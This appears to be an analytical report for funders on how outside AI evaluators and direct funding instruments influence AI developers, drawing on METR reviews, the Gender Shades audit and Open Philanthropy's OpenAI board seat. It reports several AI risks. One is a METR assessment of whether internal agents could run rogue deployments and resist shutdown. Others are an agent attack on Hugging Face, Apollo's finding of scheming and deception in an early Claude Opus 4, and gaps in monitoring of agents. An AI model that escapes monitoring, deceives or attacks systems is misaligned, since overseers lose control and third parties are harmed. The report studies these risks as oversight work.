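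The correction did not fix the survey's answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating research.

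METR published two versions of its review for each of the two 2026 reports, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one that took account of revisions. METR recommends that readers use the first. Publishing both takes little effort and is useful, because a reader who saw only the second version would think the company had made a better case than it did. A funder could make this a condition of a grant.

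Corrections help readers judge a developer's claims, but they do little by themselves to make a model safer. In each of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion before and after the changes, and the models stayed on sale throughout.

### Flaws fixed in OpenAI's testing

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, both with weights that anyone can download. OpenAI can't recall such models or stop others from retraining them for harmful purposes, so before the release it retrained the larger one itself to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It then measured whether the result reached the "High" danger level in its safety framework. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

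METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI counted 9 as adopted, while METR's breakdown adds up to 8.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other eleven. Some of the changes improved the tests considerably. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. A new model's score on that test could therefore have decided whether OpenAI classed it as High. After METR asked for extra checks, OpenAI corrected a problem that had inflated ProtocolQA scores and retested all the models. It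 also added flawed laboratory instructions to the retraining data, so that its imitation attacker would have practised finding mistakes.

OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent item, a request for clear criteria for the High level. It first said that it decides this through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. Outsiders could check how well OpenAI had measured the model's abilities, but without the thresholds they could not tell what result would have led OpenAI to class the model as High.

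OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes ten changes the company made in response to recommendations from all its outside reviewers, and gives reasons for declining three proposals. For example, OpenAI decided against repeating every test by letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt, because it expected little further gain. METR alone made eight or nine recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI explained its decisions to METR, but readers of the model card cannot tell what happened to each recommendation.

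The adoption rate also reflects the rules of the review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded the most demanding ones in advance. It did not ask METR whether to release the weights, so the review could improve the test but could not have produced a recommendation to keep the model private. After the changes, the retrained model still scored below the High level, and OpenAI released the weights.

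Outside testers have also found flaws in the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. The developers said they had fixed the flaws, but CNA reports that the testers had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

### Changes in practice

A lasting change in how a company works is worth more than a single repair because it also affects later models. The evidence that audits lead to such changes is weaker than the evidence that they lead to repairs.

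The most promising example concerns monitoring. In March 2026 METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instead of about 10%. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that roughly half of its agents' activity passes through one of its monitors. Monitoring seems to have expanded rapidly, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic also had its own reasons to monitor more, since agents were doing a growing part of its work.

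Training pressure on written reasoning is a less encouraging example. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to avoid such pressure where it could, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps toward this for future models. Yet in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz lists among the problems in the August 2026 report that models' reasoning was extensively exposed to grading. A company can sincerely accept a recommendation and still fail to carry it out, so a funder should pay for auditors to return and check whether it has.

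Outside review at Anthropic has become more regular and deeper, though its depth still varies. The first review was a trial run, and the company's safety framework has since gained a section on external review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and called their work relatively lightweight. METR's November review drew on much more internal data.

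The November work also addressed part of METR's complaint about the staff survey. In May, METR had urged Anthropic to use other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as measures of how efficient its training methods were becoming. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to analyse internal data and interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that the company would publish its own analysis. The public now knows more about how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but Scripps News does not report that Anthropic slowed down as a result.

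### A warning to four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report was broader than these reviews. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It examined each company over a period so that it could repeat the exercise later, whereas most risk assessments examine one model around the time of its release.

METR assessed whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It tested the companies' most capable internal models on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. It also used information from the companies about past incidents and how they monitor agents.

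According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

The summary does not mention any changes the four companies made in response. METR published the full report in May, and OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face in late June. OpenAI was one of the four participants, so the warning was clearly not enough to prevent a serious incident there. METR was estimating a general danger, not checking every test environment at every company, so the incident does not mean that its analysis was poor. If anything, the incident supports the warning. But none of the four companies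 had promised to act on the findings by a set date. A funder could pay METR to return after three months and publish what each company had done.

### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

There is no documented case of a leading developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an outside finding, but three episodes come fairly close.

The first case involves an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, Apollo Research tested this version, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice may have influenced the fix. However, developers routinely make early versions they never intend to release, and the system card does not report that Anthropic delayed the launch.

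The second is gpt-oss. In July 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI would delay the model to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not mention any findings by outsiders. The reviewers' recommendations may have taken up some of the extra time, but OpenAI's later account doesn't make this connection. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) credits the reviewers with changes to the testing process.

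The third delay was longer. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said the delay probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. He presented the delay as Anthropic's own decision. If that is right, a developer can make a significant sacrifice for safety without an auditor, which is encouraging for people who prefer to work with developers directly.

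Timing partly explains the lack of cases. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report five months after Opus 4 went on sale. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished its March 2026 review. A review that comes after a release cannot delay it, although it could lead the company to withdraw or restrict the model. METR also lists shorter evaluations it did before releases, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A funder who wants audits to affect launches should pay for work that starts well before the release.

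A developer could also have delayed a release quietly. Companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance, and confidentiality agreements can prevent evaluators from describing what happened, so the absence of a public case is weaker evidence than it would be in an industry with public schedules. Still, developers like to advertise their caution, and if outside findings had stopped several releases, at least one company would probably have mentioned it.

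In November, METR expressed doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company is supposed to take more precautions once a model crosses such a threshold, but only Anthropic can decide whether one of its models has. Its response to METR will be a good test of what developers do with unwelcome findings.

### The face analysis audits

Unlike the reviews of advanced AI, an older case allows a comparison between companies the auditors named and companies they did not. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned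 women.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
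| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved a great deal. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were still making about as many errors as the named companies had at first. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, these two should have had much lower error rates by August 2018. This suggests that public naming made a difference.

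This comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos at the start. They might have begun with even higher error rates and improved just as much. The researchers also chose the first three companies, which may have differed in ways that made them quicker to improve. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in spring 2017, months before they told the companies the results, so part of the improvement could have happened before the companies heard from them. IBM announced its improved version in the same month that the audit came out.

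The named companies also knew which kinds of photographs the auditors had used. They could have improved on similar photographs without improving as much on others, and Raji and Buolamwini's second test used the same set of photographs. Amazon publicly disputed their method.

Even with these doubts, the case is good evidence that an audit can influence companies without any legal power over them. The audit had several advantages that METR's reviews lack. The auditors could buy access to the products like any customer. They reported one simple number that embarrassed each company in front of its competitors, and anyone could check later whether it had fallen. The companies could also fix the problem by releasing a better product, which helped their sales. Delaying a powerful model costs a developer revenue and may let competitors overtake it, so funders should not expect embarrassment to work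 as well in persuading developers to delay.

### Why it is hard to tell what an audit caused

When a developer fixes something after an audit, it may have already planned the fix. CNA reports that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while outside testers were examining it. The audit might have sped up some repairs by only a few weeks, or had no effect on them.

Developers also have a reason to credit outside feedback generously for improvements. Doing so makes them look open, and they lose nothing by it if they would have made the improvements anyway. Evaluators have a similar reason to believe their feedback led to the improvements, since their donors want results. These accounts may be true, but a statement by either side that a review "helped" is weak evidence of its effect.

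Counting adopted recommendations can also understate an audit's effect. The count leaves out repairs that a company makes in anticipation of the audit. An auditor's questions can also change what engineers pay attention to long after the review has ended, and the count leaves that out too.

The Gujarat experiment solved this problem with random assignment, but there are too few leading developers to repeat that design. An evaluator could instead examine a randomly chosen half of a developer's safeguards this year and compare the repairs made in each half. Engineers might apply what they learned from the audited half to the other half, which would make the audit look less effective than it was.

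A simpler method is for the developer to give the auditor a dated list of scheduled repairs before the auditor reports its findings. Any repair not on the list would then be more plausibly due to the audit. A developer could pad the list to protect its reputation, but it would then have to explain why it had not finished the repairs it listed. Requiring such a list would cost a funder very little.

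For now, the best evidence comes from cases with a traceable sequence of events, such as Anthropic's corrected statement about training pressure and OpenAI's reruns of ProtocolQA. The wider monitoring at Anthropic would matter more for safety, but its sequence of events can't be traced.

### The false-reassurance objection

Sceptics argue that outside evaluators lend developers credibility without having any power over them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

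METR has also said that its early work was not auditing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, describes its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would influence the release. It had not seen the final version of GPT-4 and could not retrain the versions it did see. METR's name in OpenAI's published safety documents did not signal its approval.

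Readers who see only the headlines of METR's recent reviews could also mistake agreement that risk is low for approval of Anthropic's safety work. Between October 2025 and November 2026 METR reviewed five Anthropic reports, or sections of reports, and agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low. But in May it found the evidence inadequate, and in October Jurkovic and colleagues described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, a reason that will no longer hold as models improve.

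Some critics also object that an evaluation lets a company proceed unless an outsider finds a problem. They think a company building something potentially catastrophic should have to show that it is safe, and that money for evaluators would do more good if it went to campaigns for binding rules. They add that a lot of voluntary testing can make politicians think someone is already dealing with the danger.

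The sceptics are largely right that auditors have little power over developers. The developers chose which of METR's recommendations to accept, and no outside finding has visibly stopped a release. The sceptics' inference that evaluations are useless or harmful is weaker. METR's 2024 statement described work under much worse terms than METR has now, and the group has since published several conclusions that a developer would have preferred to avoid. Risk reports also shift some of the burden of proof to the developer, because Anthropic has to make a written case and METR can judge that the case fails, as it did in May.

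A critical report can also influence a developer through people who have power over it. A board can question management about the findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so by the time of the August 2026 risk report. Funders have little evidence yet that this route works.

Employees are another audience. During the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked the company to let its staff see the answers. Employees who knew the truth could then have spotted a false answer. METR also got permission to interview employees privately, but managed to speak to only one before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistency, though one interview is a very limited check.

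Customers and investors could reward developers that do well in audits. The face analysis case suggests that companies care about how they compare with competitors. For advanced AI, there is little direct evidence that customers have changed suppliers because of an evaluation, perhaps because the reports are long and do not include a simple number. Investors may pay more attention as the largest developers sell shares to the public.

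Lawmakers have made some use of evaluators' work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written evidence to the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and similar patterns across the industry. Having evaluators can also make regulation easier to pass, since a law that requires outside testing is more practical if organisations can already do it. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that evaluations draw effort away from regulation, but it depends on lawmakers passing such a law.

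Nobody has measured whether outside reviews make the public, politicians or customers too relaxed about AI. This danger seems greatest when an evaluator has limited access and the developer summarises the result. A funder can reduce it by requiring the evaluator to publish its own summary and state any serious weakness in the first sentence. Under that rule, METR's May review would have opened with the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, before reporting that METR agreed the risk was very low.

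## Funding a developer directly: the instruments and their leverage

An outside evaluator can tell a developer that its evidence is inadequate but can't make the developer act. A funder who deals with the developer directly hopes to gain some power to do so. That power depends partly on the legal instrument, which determines what the funder can see and block. It also depends on *leverage*, a funder's ability to change a decision because the developer would otherwise lose something it can't easily replace.

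A funder's leverage depends more on how much the developer needs the money than on the amount. Suppose a funder offers $10 million to each of two developers and asks for a yearly outside audit in return. One developer has three months of cash left and no other offers, so it will probably agree. The other is raising $1 billion and has more willing investors than it needs, so it can choose one who sets no conditions. Leverage also depends on when the money is paid. A shareholder usually can't demand the money back after investing, while a donor who pays in yearly instalments can stop paying.

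Legal power over a developer may not last without leverage. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal power to do. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI could replace its directors more easily than it could replace its main investor or its researchers.

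Of the usual instruments, a board seat gives a funder the most control over a company, and private conversations with management give the least.

### Board seats

A donor can give a developer unrestricted funding, known as general support, in exchange for a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy did this with OpenAI in 2017. A director sees budgets, plans and management's reports to the board, can question executives, and votes on the largest decisions, including who runs the company.

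One director still can't block anything the rest of the board supports. She also owes her loyalty to the company, or to its mission if it is a nonprofit, and not to the funder who put her there. Confidentiality rules may prevent her from telling the funder what she learned.

Management and the other directors can bypass a troublesome director without breaking any rules. Management chooses what goes into the board papers, and it may treat a model launch as a routine matter that needs no vote. The other directors can give sensitive work to a committee she isn't on, or wait for her term to end. A funder negotiating for a board seat should also ask for a place on the committee that handles safety, a rule that major releases come to the board, and permission for the director to speak to safety staff without an executive present.

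At some developers, an ordinary funder can't buy a board seat. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the remaining directors. A funder who wants a safety-minded director there has to persuade the trustees or the founders to choose one.

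### Written conditions

A funder can also write its demands into the investment or grant agreement. A *consent right* lets the funder veto particular actions, such as a change to the company's charter. A *covenant* is a promise by the company, for instance to admit an outside auditor every year. A consent right gives the funder more power over the listed actions than a single director has, because the funder doesn't need a majority and can act in its own interests. But the funder can't veto a decision it hasn't heard about, so the agreement should require the company to give notice and hand over the relevant documents.

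How well a funder can enforce a condition depends heavily on its wording. A court could tell whether a company had broken a promise to give an outside evaluator two weeks with each model before release, but it could do little with a promise to "prioritise safety". A condition that refers to the company's own safety framework is also weak, because the company can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. The agreement can address this by naming a fixed version or requiring the funder's consent to changes.

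Other investors may be able to remove the protection, because venture capital agreements often let a majority of the investors waive a condition on behalf of everyone. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round (Anthropic 2021). A funder who supplied $10 million of that would have held 8% of the round, too little to stop such a waiver. Many of these rights also lapse when a company lists its shares on a stock exchange.

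Even a funder who proves a breach in court may win very little, since a skipped safety test doesn't usually cost an investor money. Conditions work better when a breach has an automatic consequence, such as the loss of the next instalment or a duty to announce the breach.

### Shares, with and without votes

Shareholders get less information than directors do. A large investor in a private company can negotiate for regular financial reports, while an investor in a listed company generally gets the same documents as the public. Holders of voting shares can vote on directors and on rare events such as mergers, but not on whether the company releases a particular model. Holders of non-voting shares have only a financial stake and whatever informal hearing the company chooses to give them.

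As a developer grows, a fixed sum soon buys only a very small share of it. Anthropic's value in the 2021 round was $461 million according to Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* and $623 million according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), so $10 million bought between 1.6% and 2.2% of the company. The table shows the share a new investor could have bought with the same sum later. The values from 2022 to May 2026 are Singh's, and the last comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

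| Date | Value of Anthropic | Share bought with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $461 million to $623 million | 1.6% to 2.2% |
| 2022 | $3 billion | 0.33% |
| Late 2023 | $18 billion | 0.056% |
| Late 2025 | $183 billion | 0.0055% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.0010% |
| 3 December 2026 | $1.63 trillion | 0.0006% |

By May 2026 the share had fallen to about 0.001%, and by December it was even lower. Buying 1.6% of Anthropic in December would have cost a funder about $26 billion.

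An investor who bought in 2021 and never sold would have kept much more, but not the original percentage, because existing shares become a smaller fraction of the whole each time a company issues shares to new investors. Jaan Tallinn, who led the 2021 round, told Äripäev that later rounds had heavily diluted his firm's stake. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* values the 2021 investors' shares at around $36 billion, at a price of $74 a share. At that rate, $10 million would have become about $2.9 billion, or 0.2% of a company then valued at about $1.4 trillion. That is roughly a tenth of the percentage the investor originally held. For a philanthropist, the profit might be more useful than the remaining stake, since it could pay for a great deal of safety work elsewhere.

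The funder also became much easier to replace. The $10 million was 8% of what Anthropic was raising in 2021, but it would have been 0.015% of the $65 billion round in May 2026. *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Anthropic takes in $10 million in under 90 minutes.

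Buying shares in Anthropic cannot give an investor a majority of the vote on general matters. When the company went public in November 2026, it sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. NDTV Profit reports that its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no general voting rights. The seven co-founders together control a single Class F share, which pays no dividends but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic's prospectus warns Class A buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

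A large investor may have leverage over a developer even without voting rights. Business Today estimated Google's stake in Anthropic at $187 billion and Amazon's at $150 billion. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, which it would struggle to replace quickly. A philanthropist who offers only money has no comparable leverage.

### Board observers

An observer attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote, so the funder learns almost as much as it would through a director but cannot block decisions. An observer does not usually owe the company a director's duty of loyalty, so she can represent the funder's interests more openly, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement.

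The company can normally ask an observer to leave while the board discusses legal advice, trade secrets or a conflict of interest. At an AI developer, these exceptions could easily cover discussion of a dangerous unreleased model. Directors can also settle a difficult question privately before the meeting. An observer's seat is most useful to a funder that also holds a consent right, because the observer may hear of a decision in time for the funder to veto it.

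### Safety grants and fungibility

A grant for a named safety project gives the funder some control over that project and little else. The funder can approve the plan, read progress reports, check the accounts and withhold the next payment. It has no say in which models the company trains or releases.

A developer can obey every term of a grant and still do little extra safety work, because money given for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. This is called *fungibility*. Suppose a funder gives a developer $5 million to study how to monitor AI agents, and the developer had already planned to spend $4 million on this work. It spends the grant as agreed and moves its own $4 million elsewhere.

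| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending on monitoring research | $4 million | none |
| Funder's spending on monitoring research | none | $5 million |
| Total monitoring research | $4 million | $5 million |
| Developer's money freed for other uses | none | $4 million |

The accounts would correctly show that the whole $5 million grant went to monitoring research. But total spending on that research rose by only $1 million, so each extra dollar of research cost the funder five dollars. The other $4 million in effect paid for whatever the company wanted next, which might be a larger model. If the developer puts 10% of its spare money into safety, that adds $400,000 and brings the gain to $1.4 million. A funder who thinks faster AI development is dangerous could reasonably conclude that this grant did more harm than good.

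The funder could require the developer to keep spending its own $4 million. Total spending would then be $9 million, and all of the grant would be additional. But only the company knows what it would have spent without the grant, and it has a reason to give a low figure. Last year's accounts are a useful check, although a fast-growing company's safety budget would probably have risen anyway.

A funder may find it easier to choose work that the developer has little commercial reason to do. For example, a company might never pay for research that mainly helps its competitors make their models safer. Donations to independent evaluators can also replace money that another donor would have given, but that donor is less likely than a developer to spend the freed money on training a model.

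### Shareholder resolutions

Investors can put a proposal to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Most such proposals in the United States are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins. Investors who file a proposal see only what the company publishes and can't block anything. They hope that a strong vote will embarrass management or that the threat of one will lead to a deal.

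Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, counted about 55 AI-related shareholder proposals in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. They work for SHARE, a Canadian nonprofit that files such proposals itself. The proposals mostly asked for reports and assessments, and their main topics were human rights, misinformation, disclosure and the environment, not catastrophic risk.

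Share structure strongly affects the results. In 2025 SHARE asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to assess how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. The proposal won 37.7% of the independent vote but only 14.3% of the total, because Alphabet has a class of shares with extra votes. At Meta in 2024, a proposal for annual reports on AI misinformation won 53.6% of the independent vote and still failed. A proposal about how Netflix uses AI did better, with 43.3% of the total vote.

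Some shareholder proposals succeed without a vote, so vote counts miss them. The AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast in 2024 after reaching agreements with both. A company with a controlling shareholder can resist shareholder pressure for much longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

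Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, including on shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A proposal could attract publicity but could not pass without the founders' support. Private developers such as OpenAI have no public annual meeting where an outsider could raise the subject.

### Private dialogue

An investor can also talk to management, but the company decides what to tell the investor and whether to take the investor's advice. A small shareholder may get a hearing if the company values its reputation or expertise. According to ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*, the Omidyar Network and two other foundations together invested $5 million in Anthropic in 2024, and the Omidyar Network describes its conversations with the company as productive.

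Other investors may be asking for the opposite. In March 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Mathews (2026) spoke to six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found that some supported the company and others disagreed with its position. She expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

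Research from other industries suggests how often dialogue succeeds. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied one large institutional investor that tried to influence 613 American public companies between 1999 and 2009. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), a summary of the research, reports 2,152 attempts, each of which could involve several rounds of contact. The company made the requested change in 18% of them. The rate was 24% for requests about corporate governance, such as how a board works, and 13% for environmental and social requests. Successful attempts took nearly a year and a half on average.

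The investor succeeded more often at companies that cared about their reputation and had the capacity to change, and at those where it had succeeded before. Working with other investors also helped, particularly on environmental and social requests. In the year after a successful attempt began, the companies' share prices rose by 7.1% more than those of similar-sized companies. They did not react to unsuccessful attempts.

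These figures are probably optimistic for AI safety. The investor chose its targets, and some companies might have made the changes anyway, so the 18% figure doesn't measure how often dialogue caused a change. The companies were all public, and a private or founder-controlled developer has less reason to worry about losing a vote if talks fail. Many of the successful requests also seem to have been good for shareholders, while delaying a profitable model may not be. A typical successful dialogue might also end several models too late, since Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5 in the year and a half after May 2025.

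The findings on reputation and cooperation are more encouraging. AI developers depend on customers' trust, and ten small investors who make the same specific request are harder to dismiss than one.

### When voting beats selling

An investor who fails to persuade a company can keep the shares and go on voting, or sell them. Economists call these options "voice" and "exit". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares them in a mathematical model of companies that pollute.

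In the model, a company causes harm *h* unless it pays a cost *d* to become clean. Society gains if it becomes clean whenever *h* is greater than *d*. Each investor owns a fraction *s* of the company and gives other people's welfare a weight *λ* (lambda) between 0, which is pure selfishness, and 1. An investor votes for the clean option if

−*s* × *d* + *λ* × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > 0

The first term is the investor's own loss. The bracket is the benefit to everyone else, which is the avoided harm minus the other shareholders' losses. If the investor owns a tiny fraction of the company, the first term is close to zero and the condition becomes *h* > *d* for anyone with a *λ* above zero. A majority of investors who care even slightly about others will therefore vote for the option that is best for society.

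Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which chose in 1984 to release a toxic substance into the Ohio River. Burning the waste would have cost $19 million and avoided harm worth an estimated $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so their share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. They would have favoured burning the waste only if their *λ* was above about 0.01. An investor today with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would lose 19 cents in the same situation. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

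Selling is weaker in the model because less scrupulous investors buy the shares. The price may fall a little, but usually not enough to make the company change. Nobody sells and no company becomes clean unless some investors care enough that they would pay most of the clean-up cost themselves. Sales also take no money from the company. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency group FTX sold its stake in Anthropic to other investors in 2024, the roughly $1.3 billion went to FTX's creditors.

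The case for voting assumes that the vote is binding, that shareholders are diversified, that most of them care at least a little about other people, and that everyone knows the size of the harm and the cost of avoiding it. Microsoft fits these assumptions better than most AI companies because it has many diversified shareholders and no controlling founder. Yet a 2024 proposal there on AI misinformation won only 21% support, according to Makinde and Lee. This does not refute the model, because the vote was advisory and fund managers cast many of the votes, perhaps without knowing what their clients wanted.

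The model fits Anthropic poorly. Seven founders can decide a general vote, so the outcome depends on their values and finances rather than those of a diversified majority. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders may use special share classes to make this kind of pressure harder to apply. The founders may still vote for safety, since they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, and so would personally lose less from a costly precaution. But an outside investor's votes have almost no effect on the outcome. Investors in a private developer are also more likely to hold large stakes, which the model predicts will lead them to put more weight on profit.

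Uncertainty about the harm makes shareholder voting less effective at every AI developer. Investors in a polluting factory can estimate the damage, but experts disagree widely about the danger from a new AI model, and the company knows more about it than its shareholders do. A good outside audit would help investors vote sensibly, though this would matter only if they had enough votes to affect the outcome.

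Broccardo and colleagues find that when most shareholders are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, although neither generally produces the best outcome. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the publicity selling can bring. A shareholder vote makes the news once or twice, but a campaign to sell can make the news each time a well-known person or institution joins. A respected funder with a tiny stake in a founder-controlled company may therefore have more effect by selling publicly and explaining why than by voting.

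## What direct funders have achieved at AI companies

A few philanthropists and foundations have tried to make AI developers safer by funding them directly. They have used most of the available methods, from owning a tiny stake to legally controlling a whole company.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million in general support, paid over three years. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organisation's safety and governance work with one other director.

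Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. It thought a funder with a role inside OpenAI could encourage safety research there, make such research more respectable elsewhere, and learn enough to react to unpredictable events. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

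Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister, and he lived in the same house as Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. These ties may have affected the decision to fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two developers that best fitted its strategy, and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. They were right that OpenAI would matter, but a funder that relies on a developer's employees for advice is less likely to hear the case against funding that developer.

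Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the main risks.

### What the seat changed

OpenAI clearly remained a leading developer, but the evidence on agreement about risk is less encouraging. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). So by 2021, some of the people the funder knew best at OpenAI had lost confidence in the company's approach.

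It is much harder to say whether the seat made a concrete difference. No public account identifies a decision that Karnofsky changed. Someone who worked on the grant for the funder has said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. By one second-hand account, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff believed the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can't check either statement. Directors do much of their work in private conversation, so even a very effective director may leave no public record.

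The grant may have influenced the structure that OpenAI adopted in 2019, during the grant's three-year term. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors controlled. OpenAI capped investors' profits and told every investor that the mission came before profit. A safety-minded director would probably have wanted these terms, but Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required the nonprofit to keep control anyway. In the same restructuring, OpenAI dropped its stated aim of working free from any need to make money.

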